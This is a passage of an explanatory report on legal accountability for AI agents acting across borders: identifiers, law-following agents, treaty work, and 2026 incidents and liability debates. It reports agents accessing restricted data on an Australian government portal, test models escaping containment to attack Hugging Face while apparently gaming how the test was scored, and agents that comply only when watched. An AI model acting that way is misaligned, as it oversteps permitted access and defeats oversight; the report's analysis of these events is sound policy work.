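Publishers reply that this anonymity has let AI companies take their work and overload their servers. Bailey and Vartanian accept that the harm is real. But nearly all of the critics' examples involve software that only reads. An agent that writes to a private person or places an order asks someone to rely on it, so that person has a much stronger claim to know who is behind it. Chan and colleagues drew a similar line in 2024, suggesting that agents should need IDs to contact humans or make large payments, but not to use other services. Under this rule, the Toronto agent would have needed an ID to send its 400 messages but not to read the listings.

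### Small developers and gatekeepers

EFF discussed the IETF's work in an article that Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*. It argued that if websites accepted only agents on an approved list, a student who writes an agent at home, without a compliance department, might have to pay a larger company to run it or give up. It also warned that sites could demand licence fees from every authenticated bot, which startups, researchers and archivists could not afford.

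Chan and colleagues suggest that a service modeled on Let's Encrypt could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. Let's Encrypt is a free service that automated the security certificates websites need for encrypted connections, which made encryption routine for sites with no budget. Web Bot Auth is already fairly open to people who run their own agents, since anyone with a domain can publish a key. Warner's draft treats people who run an agent for personal use as providers, so they would also have to register, but the FTC could let them do so by self-attestation.

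Getting a key is therefore easy, but the power lies with whoever decides which keys to accept. Most site owners will probably use the default settings of a company such as Cloudflare rather than judge agents one by one, and shops will follow Visa's list. Cloudflare and Visa are both headquartered in the United States, and a Brazilian provider they turned down might be shut out of shops in countries whose laws allow its agent. The best remedy anyone has proposed is a public appeal, like the one in Warner's draft, but it would apply only to large platforms and would require a Brazilian company to argue its case in Washington.

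### Missing and false identifiers

Criminals will not identify themselves, and Chan and colleagues concede that people could lend IDs to each other or run agents without any. Number plates have the same weakness, but a car without plates stands out because nearly every other car has them. An unsigned web request doesn't stand out in this way, because it may come from a person. Sites could ask for an ID only from visitors who fail a test meant to tell humans from software, but software has become good at such tests. To deal with large groups of unidentified agents, Chan and colleagues would enlist the companies that rent out computing power. Those companies could notice hundreds of agents working at once, but not one agent running on a home computer.

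False details are another problem, as the history of domain names shows. For years, anyone could look up the name and address of a domain's owner in a public directory. A 2010 study for ICANN, which oversees domain names, found that only about 23 per cent of the records met a strict standard of accuracy. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, registrars hid most personal details, and police and trademark owners complained that they could no longer find people. The directory had exposed the home addresses of owners who gave honest details, but it had not reliably identified those who lied. An agent registry would do better to verify a few facts and keep them private than to publish unverified details.

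Identifiers can be useful even if criminals avoid them, because most of the disputes in the lens example involve no criminals. The provider is a known company and the user is a private buyer, but the seller cannot find either of them.

### Keys that other countries may not recognise

Electronic signatures are verified the same way in Hamburg and Toronto, but their legal effect may differ. In the EU, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It must come from a service that an EU state has approved or a foreign service that the EU has formally recognised. A Canadian user's key will rarely meet that condition. However, an EU court cannot reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is not qualified. The seller could therefore still rely on the signed message, but she might need an expert to explain how the provider issued the key and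 who controlled it.

UNCITRAL adopted a model law on recognising foreign identity services in 2022. Like its model law on automated contracts, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. Even without such legislation, shops and platforms can agree by contract to accept each other's credentials, as banks in different countries accept each other's cards.

Vehicle registration shows the uses and limits of identifiers that other countries recognise. Under road-traffic treaties, a driver can take a car abroad on its home plates. EU states also let each other look up who owns a vehicle after offences such as speeding. Even so, the European Commission estimated that in 2019 about 40 per cent of offences by drivers from other member states went unpunished, because authorities could not identify the driver or could not collect the fine. Since this happens even within the EU, which has a shared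 system of plates, agent identifiers are unlikely to ensure that foreign users pay every judgment.

### Four hundred messages with a reference number

If the provider gave the lens errand an ID, each message could open by stating that an AI agent wrote it for a private buyer in Canada, and give the provider's name and a reference number. The sellers could check the number on the provider's website before trusting it.

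A Web Bot Auth signature would not achieve this by itself, because it goes to the marketplace, which would have to pass the information on to the seller. An email from the agent would probably carry a signature under DKIM, a 2007 standard that shows which domain takes responsibility for a message. This would identify the provider if the agent used the provider's domain. If the agent wrote from the user's own email account, the signature would belong to the email company, and nothing would show that an agent was involved.

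The provider would also have to choose between one ID for the whole errand and a new one for each message. With a single ID, a marketplace could see that the same agent had written to hundreds of people, and stop it if it was lying to them. But sellers who shared their messages with each other could work out what one person was shopping for and how much they had offered each seller. It would make sense to show the errand's ID to the marketplace and give each seller a separate reference, which only the provider could connect to the others.

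This might not satisfy the European Commission, whose guidelines on the AI Act call for an agent to disclose the person it acts for. "A private buyer in Canada" describes the user but doesn't name them. However, a reference that a court can trace would protect the sellers almost as well as 400 copies of the user's name, and the Commission could amend its guidelines to accept one.

The Hamburg seller could ask the provider for the name behind the reference, but the provider would probably refuse without a court order. A US federal court can order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, even one not yet filed. People in Japan have used this procedure to identify anonymous reviewers on American platforms. The seller could apply in California and, if the judge agreed, learn who the user was and what they had told the agent to do.

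The provider might also have deleted the log by the time she discovered her mistake a month later, although German law would normally give her about three years to sue. An identifier requirement would therefore have to set how long the provider must keep the record behind each number. A seller in Brazil could use the same American procedure, but hiring a lawyer in California would cost more than the price of most lenses.

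## 2025–2026: Agents that follow local law, and cooperation between states

An identifier mostly helps the seller in Brazil after something has gone wrong. Brazil can make rules to protect her but has little power over a company in California, and neither country's authorities see the whole errand. To address this, researchers and lawyers have proposed that the agent check the law of each place its actions affect before it acts, or that states coordinate their rules.

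### Building agents that obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should build agents that serve their users loyally but refuse illegal acts, even when users ask for them. The article's main concern is government, where an agent that carried out any order could replace officials who might have refused, and where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing afterwards. For private companies, the researchers are unsure what the law should require before release, but they suggest it could at least make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

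O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code, as earlier writers imagined, because language models can read a statute as written, look up amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Translation into code might work for a speed limit but is unlikely to work for a duty to take reasonable care. The researchers also want the law to place duties directly on agents, in addition to holding the people behind them liable.

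The article is mostly about American law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also considers how an agent could work out which country's law applies to a given act before following it. The agent could use live location data, what the provider knows about the user, and any agreement that specifies which law applies. Developers could give it an up-to-date legal database for each country to query before acting, and include rules for choosing between countries' laws in its standing instructions.

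The same paper suggests that agents should follow the rules that would bind a human in their position, whether or not those rules apply to software. In the Australian login case, a prosecutor might be unable to convict anyone because no human intended the break-in, but an agent that treated itself as bound by the hacking law would have stopped at the login.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a more elaborate system, the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which a registry ties each agent to an identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument", roughly a contract that software can also apply, sets out what the agent may do, and the system checks each act against it as the agent works. A "legal context clause" can bring in the statutes and court decisions in force at that moment. The responsible person or company can revoke the agent's authority.

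Some of these checks are simple, such as whether a lens costs more than 100,000 yen. But deciding whether a message counts as an inquiry under Canada's anti-spam law takes judgement, and putting the question into a contract doesn't make the answer more certain. The architecture's clearest benefit is that someone identifiable is accountable for the agent. The paper lists people who stay outside the system among the architecture's limits, and testing it in practice among the open questions.

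### Before writing to a seller in Brazil

Suppose the lens agent finds a listing by a private seller in Recife and runs a legal check before writing to her.

The agent first has to find the relevant places. The listing gives Recife, the user's account and card point to Toronto, and the provider knows that it is in California and its servers are in Ireland. The agent can't yet discard any of these. Even Ireland may matter to a message between Canada and Brazil, because Canada's anti-spam law depends on where the sending computer is. The agent therefore has to read some of the rules before it can tell which places matter.

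Next, it retrieves those rules. Brazil's data-protection law probably exempts the user, who is shopping privately, but the provider needs a lawful ground for handling the seller's name and town. A legitimate interest in answering her advertisement may be enough. The Canadian law exempts a simple inquiry about goods for sale. The marketplace's terms may forbid automated messages.

The agent then looks for conflicts, where one law requires what another forbids. There would be a conflict, for example, if Brazil required agents to name their users and Canada's privacy law allowed this only with the user's consent. Most differences between national laws are not conflicts, because one law just demands more than the other and the agent can satisfy both by following the stricter one.

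Finally, the agent acts, asks or stops. It can send a plain question about the lens and disclose that an AI wrote it. It should ask the user before giving the user's name or offering an old camera in part exchange. If the marketplace forbids automated messages, it should stop and tell the user. It should also stop if the next step requires getting past a login without permission. So many countries punish this that the agent hardly needs to know whose law applies.

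Software can easily repeat this check 400 times, but a user who gets 400 questions will soon approve everything without reading. Asking once per country would be better. The check would also miss some of the worst mistakes. If the agent sincerely reported that the Hamburg seller's lens was a replica, because it had misread a photograph or invented a fact, a search of German law would not reveal the error.

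### Tests of legal knowledge

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep the laws of different jurisdictions apart. Legal professionals reviewed its 6,149 questions, which apply the laws of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

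The researchers set three kinds of task. In the first, the question named one jurisdiction and the model had to choose the right conclusion for it. In the second, the model had to choose among ready-made sets of conclusions, each covering all three jurisdictions. In the third, it had to match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a pool, and the main score counted an answer only if all three matches were right.

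| Model | One named jurisdiction | Ready-made set of three | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often recall the rules but attribute them to the wrong legal system. The models also cited sources poorly. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing citations, GPT-5.6 scored 60 when the question named one jurisdiction and about 19 on the matching task. Access to a legal database helped models only a little in getting both the answer and the citation right, which is a concern for any plan that relies on such databases.

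The low matching scores may exaggerate the problem. Before the legal professionals saw the questions, the researchers had three models answer them and kept only the questions on which all three agreed. Two of those models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it is odd that their successors failed most of the matching questions. The format of the answers may explain part of the drop. The screening probably raised scores on the easier tasks, since it removed questions on which the models disagreed.

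*CrossLex* also doesn't test whether a model can choose the applicable law, because it tells the model which jurisdictions to consider. The scores are some evidence of how well an agent would apply Brazilian rules once it had decided to, but not of whether it would have thought of the Canadian anti-spam law. Correct answers in an exam also don't show that an agent will obey the law while trying to finish a task.

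### Whose law, and which laws

For cases where the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide. This would keep it from acting on its own eccentric legal theories. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so an agent could not treat an act as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence or bribe the judge.

When acting across borders, the agent would also have to predict which court would hear a dispute, since German and Californian courts choose the applicable law differently. It could avoid this problem by obeying every law that might apply, but then the strictest country would set the rules for everyone's agents, as Johnson and Post feared for websites. A better default would be to follow the recipient's law on how to treat the recipient, and the user's law on what the user may buy. A provider could explain this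 default to users in two sentences, though it wouldn't settle every case.

Unjust laws are a harder problem. An agent that obeyed local law everywhere might refuse to help someone contact a dissident, or give a dissident's messages to the police. *Legal Alignment* bases much of its case on the legitimacy of laws made by accountable, democratic institutions. That is a good reason to prefer a statute to a company's private rules, but little reason to obey a dictatorship's decree. O'Keefe and colleagues would not make agents follow every law. They accept that an agent should sometimes be able to do things that may prove unlawful, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

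Someone still has to choose which laws the agents follow. A company with customers in 100 countries will not want to publish a list of governments whose laws its agents ignore. It could avoid most of this difficulty by starting with acts that nearly every country punishes, such as breaking into computers, fraud and theft. That would have covered the Australian login. Privacy and marketing rules vary more, but mistakes about them usually do less damage, so the company can reasonably handle them by setting defaults and asking the user.

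### False confidence and hidden locations

A widely used agent that misreads Brazilian law might repeat the mistake in every errand involving Brazil until somebody noticed, whereas a human assistant's misreading would spoil only one errand. Court rulings would affect agents' behaviour just as quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the United States, and suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

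Agents might also only appear to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) criticises the proposal because training and testing may reward simulated compliance, so that an agent behaves lawfully only when it seems to be under observation. This is a strong reason to keep the provider liable even if its agent looked up the law. A log of legal checks is useful evidence of what the agent did, but making it a complete defence would give providers an incentive to produce logs that look good.

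Users can hide where they are by routing their traffic through another country or giving a false address. This defeats rules that depend on the user's location, such as a country's ban on selling certain goods to its residents. It has less effect on rules that protect sellers, because the agent gets the seller's location from the listing. A determined user can also run an open model at home and remove the location check entirely.

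O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dealing with such agents indirectly. A government's own agents could refuse to do business with any agent whose identifier did not include a certificate showing a minimum score on tests of legal compliance. If an agent without such safeguards drew a person into a bad contract, the law could let that person cancel it. Shops could also require certificates without waiting for legislation. But a shop in Japan would have to decide whether to trust a certificate issued in Canada, which would be easier if their governments cooperated.

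### The Hague Conference and UNCITRAL

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which has 93 members, drafts treaties in that field. It would be the natural place to negotiate common rules for AI agents, but it has not started. Its governing council met in March 2026 and told the secretariat to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, "subject to available resources", and to report in 2027, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). Anything beyond monitoring, including work on a legal framework, would need a further decision by the council.

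The secretariat had explained in January that it was giving priority to expert groups on central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens. In the same report, HCCH returned to the problem of locating the parties to an automated contract and listed several other open questions:

- what connects an automated contract to a country if the parties have not chosen a court or a law;
- whether traditional ideas about how people make and perform a contract still work when software does both;
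- how existing treaties on private international law apply to disputes about AI;
- what to do when countries regulate automated contracts differently;
- how far compulsory consumer protection limits the parties' choice of law;
- when a court may refuse a foreign judgment on grounds of public policy.

The lens purchase raises nearly all of these, and courts will have to answer them case by case in the meantime.

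Another HCCH project could help sooner, although it is not about AI. A working group has drafted a convention for when courts in different countries hear the same or related disputes. This could happen if the Hamburg seller sued the provider in Germany while the provider asked a Californian court to declare that it owed her nothing, much as Yahoo did after losing in Paris. In 2027 the council will decide whether to send the draft to a formal negotiating meeting that autumn.

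UNCITRAL went a little further in July, when it decided to work with the European Law Institute on model contract terms. The Institute had proposed the project as a complement to UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting, according to a May note from UNCITRAL's secretariat, *Work programme of the Commission* (2026).

In July UNCITRAL also scheduled a joint session with HCCH in Vienna for 9 to 13 November 2026, to be followed by a meeting in The Hague in January 2027. The subjects were digital platforms, digital payments and the use of digital assets as collateral. These matter to agents that shop and pay, but automated contracting was not among them. According to ICLRC, participants in July stressed that the work should not extend to consumer transactions. Rules within that limit would not help the Toronto user or the private sellers.

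Work on resolving disputes through online platforms may be more useful to them, because a marketplace's complaints desk is a more realistic option than any court for a dispute over a few hundred euros. Experts have proposed standards for how online dispute resolution services are run and how they handle individual cases, and UNCITRAL is still researching the subject.

The closest HCCH has come to working on agent credentials is a proposal from the European Law Institute in December 2025 that the two bodies jointly explore the private international law of digital identity tokens. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for incident reports in February 2025. If governments used it, an authority in Brazil could more easily compare an incident with one in Australia, but it does not oblige companies or governments to report anything.

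### Treaties, mutual recognition and acting alone

States that want to do more have three main options. They can negotiate a treaty, agree with a few partners to recognise each other's decisions or credentials, or make rules on their own.

| Option | Speed | Coverage | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Years to negotiate, often many more to gain members | Every state that joins | Each state that joins |
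| Mutual recognition | About two to three years from signature for the first American agreements on electronic evidence | Two states or a small group | The states concerned |
| Unilateral rule | Just over three years from proposal to entry into force for the EU AI Act | Anyone the rule names, but mainly those with business or assets there | Only the state that makes the rule |

HCCH's convention on recognising foreign judgments shows how slow a treaty can be. Governments began discussing the subject in 1992, concluded the convention in 2019 and brought it into force in 2023. They also had to leave things out to reach agreement. When a judgment rests only on where the defendant caused the harm, the convention covers death, injury and damage to physical property, but not purely financial loss. Even if both Germany and Canada applied it, the Hamburg seller probably could not use it to collect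 her €20,000 and would have to rely on Canada's own, more generous rules.

Unilateral rules need no foreign consent, but they are hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the country, as Britain found with 4chan. The company's home government may also resent the attempt to regulate it. Acting alone is not always faster than cooperating, since the EU took about as long over the AI Act as the United States and Britain took to bring their evidence agreement into force.

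Mutual recognition looks like the best next step for agent credentials. Suppose Canada and Brazil agreed on how a provider must verify its users. The Recife seller could then check an agent's identifier through a Brazilian service, and a Brazilian authority could ask its Canadian counterpart for the user's name after a serious complaint. Because the provider is Californian, the United States would have to join the arrangement, or the arrangement would have to bind companies that serve Canadian users.

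Such agreements depend on trust, which one partner can undermine. Britain's secret order to Apple, for example, undermined trust in its evidence-sharing agreement with the United States. These agreements also tend to exclude poorer countries, which have less to offer in negotiations, so sellers there would deal with the same agents but have less protection. A treaty could include these countries, but agreements among more governments usually impose weaker obligations. The dispute over the UN cybercrime convention also shows the danger of cooperating with governments that punish their critics.

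Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi's proposal for "treaty-following AI" combines the two approaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists it among the work that followed O'Keefe's article. States would agree on a treaty, and agents would refuse instructions that breached it. An agent would no longer have to choose between national laws for the acts the treaty covered, and governments rather than companies would have decided which acts those were. But governments would first have to negotiate the treaty, and a state that stayed out could still host agents that ignored it.

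## 2026: Agents that entered computer systems abroad

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally got into an Australian government website, much like the Australian login in the lens example. A month later, other OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted both breaches, so investigators did not have to trace an internet address to find out who was behind them. The remaining question is who is guilty of what when no human chose to break in. Few cross-border hacking cases get far enough to raise it.

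### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and publishes spending figures through an online statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

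According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

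OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing records of billions of training and test runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email and three months after the breach happened.

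Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that waiting was a mistake and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Australia could not have used its power to regulate conduct that affects its territory if nobody there had known about the breach.

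Probably no law required OpenAI to send the email. Australia's data-breach rules cover personal information and require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report some incidents, mainly those that kill or injure someone or point to a catastrophic risk. Those reports go to a Californian state office, which has no duty to tell the Australian government.

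### The review and the planned law

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and ordered a review, which would also examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution.

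The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly. It is unclear whether the police ever received a formal referral.

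PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government, whose procedures assumed a malicious attacker, so officials were slow to see the wider implications of an accident. It made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government accepted all of them. They include:

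- considering a duty to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour (acts that the people running the AI did not intend);
- exploring legal protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses;
- considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop AI models.

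Another recommendation is to encourage leading AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, with the stated aim of "maximis[ing] leverage" over them. Ofcom's unpaid fines and the fine that Shein paid show that penalties are easier to enforce against companies with something to lose in the country. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads a new government council on AI, similarly said that a regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for advanced AI (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). But companies gain leverage too, because a government that has spent years attracting a company's data centres may be reluctant to punish it.

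The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator with power to impose heavy penalties. Companies would have to keep their systems secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents to the government quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

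Covering every stage of development is the most important part of the plan for cases like this one. Many laws that reach foreign companies apply only when those companies sell or offer something to customers, and the EU AI Act excludes much of the testing done before release. The Medicare agent was not for sale. But the government has not said which foreign developers the law would cover. If it covered only those that offer their models in Australia, a company with no Australian customers could run the same kind of test and cause the same kind of breach without a duty to report it.

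### Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability without the usual guardrails. The models got out of their test environment and into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

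In its own report, OpenAI blamed weak containment and incentives that rewarded finishing a task over staying within limits, as well as the models themselves, according to Marks & Clerk's *Open AI releases detailed report into Hugging Face hack*. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that no human operator knew of the attack or permitted it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. On 16 November he sued the company in a state court in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) sets out the two main claims. Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting infrastructure and the public at risk. He also argues that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants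 the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its actions since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. To prove deception, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends largely on how the court counts violations.

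The nuisance claim could lead to broader orders but is less certain to succeed. Bonta's best precedent is a 2017 ruling against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million in 2019. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to treat the marketing of opioids as a public nuisance, partly because it thought the doctrine didn't suit lawful products. OpenAI can also argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right of the public. California would then have to rely on the risk of future harm. Bonta says the breach was one of 80 known incidents, and has warned about the power grid.

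The suit raises almost none of the jurisdictional problems that foreign states face. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, along with most of the people, documents and money that a court would need. The alleged wrong is the way it developed and tested its models, so the location of the servers its agents entered hardly matters. An order to contain test agents better would protect Services Australia as much as anyone in California. But the civil penalties would go to public bodies in California, and victims abroad have no say in whether the state's attorney general sues or settles.

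### Who else has acted

The BBC described California's suit as apparently the first by an American state over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's safety and its use by minors. The EU's AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no penalty has been reported so far. Australia has accepted an apology of sorts and turned to legislation.

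OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It is unclear whether any has claimed compensation. Many probably have little to claim, since an intruder that only reads some settings causes few losses beyond the cost of checking. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* points out that individuals in Australia may be able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy. But this right, which dates from 2025, requires the invasion to be intentional or reckless, and the Medicare agent apparently reached no personal data.

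### How far Australian law reaches

Australia's computer offences cover conduct abroad if a result occurs in Australia, even when the accused is a foreign company. This is an effects test, and an intrusion into a server in Australia easily meets it. A foreigner who acted entirely abroad has a defence if the other country has no corresponding offence, but the United States has such an offence. The attorney-general must also consent to prosecuting a foreigner for conduct entirely abroad, which gives the government a chance to consider the diplomatic consequences.

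The basic offence is causing unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind some form of access control. OpenAI might have disputed whether everything the agent read on a public statistics site was restricted, but it would have found it harder to deny causing the access. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and let it use the internet.

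The prosecution would most likely fail on the mental element, because the accused must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. A more serious offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, covers people who change data and are reckless about the damage. The agent's test file changed something on the server, but for this offence the accused must also know that the change was unauthorised.

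### Whose intent?

A person who tells an agent to break into a website is in the same legal position as someone who uses any other hacking tool. Responsibility is hard to assign only when nobody gave that instruction. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that the usual rules still apply to an organisation whose systems an agent has entered, but that the law is much less clear about who is responsible for the attack.

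The employee who set the Medicare task presumably wanted spending figures. In *Quoine*, the Singapore case about mistaken cryptocurrency trades, the court looked at what the programmer knew. That approach would not help a prosecutor here, because no engineer wrote an instruction to enter the portal, and the company seems to have found out weeks later. American courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's knowledge. This can show that a company understood a risk, but it is much harder to prove intent this way when no employee intended the agent to enter the portal.

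The agent's own reasoning may be some of the best evidence of a state of mind. If its log recorded that the files were off limits and that it would read them anyway, a court could treat this as the company's knowledge, as it would under agency law. But criminal courts have traditionally looked for guilt in people and companies, and the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case that an AI assistant is a tool and cannot be the one accessing a computer.

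Attributing the agent's reasoning to the company could also clear a company that deserves some blame. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found incidents of its own. It had mistakenly told its Claude models that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding involving an outside partner. A human tester told the same thing would reasonably have assumed that every target was part of the exercise, and so would not have known that the access was unauthorised, even though the people who set up the test had made the important mistake.

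### Recklessness

Legislators could extend the access offence to people who were reckless. Under Australian federal law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it when the circumstances do not justify doing so. Prosecutors would then have to prove that someone whose state of mind counts as OpenAI's knew its agent might well break in somewhere and let it run anyway. They would not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the agent in the Medicare portal.

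This rule is attractive because it becomes stricter as developers learn more. OpenAI could perhaps have said in June 2026 that a research task seemed harmless, but it could hardly say so now that it has notified more than 100 organisations. According to the Australian review, "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now." Removing the usual safeguards from an agent with internet access would also be evidence that the developer knew it was taking a risk.

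The main objection is that recklessness depends on awareness, so the developers that test their models most thoroughly would be the easiest to convict. A developer that never looked for dangerous behaviour could truthfully say it did not know. Courts can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by asking whether the risk was justified, since a company that finds a danger and contains it well is not acting unreasonably. A prosecutor in Canberra would still need internal documents from California to prove what anyone there knew.

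### Corporate fault

Companies have no minds of their own, so the law must either attribute an employee's state of mind to the company or find fault in the company itself. In American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, which means there must be a guilty employee. Australia's Criminal Code also allows prosecutors to prove a company's fault through its culture, for example by showing that it tolerated or encouraged breaches of the law, or that the company failed to create a culture that required compliance.

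In theory, this fits the summer's events well. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." A culture also explains many small decisions that no single person would recognise as criminal.

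Australian prosecutors have hardly ever used the provision. They would still have to show that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the physical act, and no court has decided whether "agent" here can include software. The provision also does not obviously cover the incentives that OpenAI's report describes if they came from the way the models were trained. It concerns workplace culture, and a company with cautious staff can still train a model to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

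The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes letting courts infer a company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and cites METR on how complex and expensive these investigations are. Prosecutors would also have to wait for a pattern to form, and people would be harmed in the meantime.

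### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the prosecution has to prove only what happened. Many countries use it for pollution and unsafe food. An Australian court would ask whether OpenAI's agent entered a restricted system without permission, and the company could defend itself by showing that it made an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts.

Removing the need to prove fault would help prosecutors more in cross-border cases than in domestic ones. The portal's records are in Australia, but almost everything that could prove a state of mind is in California, and getting it requires a formal request for evidence. A prosecutor could then do without most of those documents, but would still need evidence connecting the visit to the company.

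But the rule would treat a developer that took every sensible precaution much the same as one that took none, except in sentencing. That is harder to defend in criminal law than in a claim for compensation, where somebody has to bear the loss. The rule could also cover far too many people, because if everyone who substantially contributes to an intrusion is guilty, the Toronto user who asked for camera lenses could be guilty of a crime in Australia.

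Fines alone may also have little effect on the largest companies. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Imprisoning executives without proof of fault would be unjust, so the criminal liability Walsh wants cannot be strict liability.

### Failure to prevent

The Australian review suggested an offence that would punish an AI model's developer if the model does harm and the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared the problem to a loaded gun and said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

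The idea comes from bribery laws. Since 2011, a company that does business in Britain has committed an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, and Britain extended the approach to fraud in 2025. JD Supra's *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that lawyers already advise companies to update their "reasonable procedures" to address fraud that uses AI.

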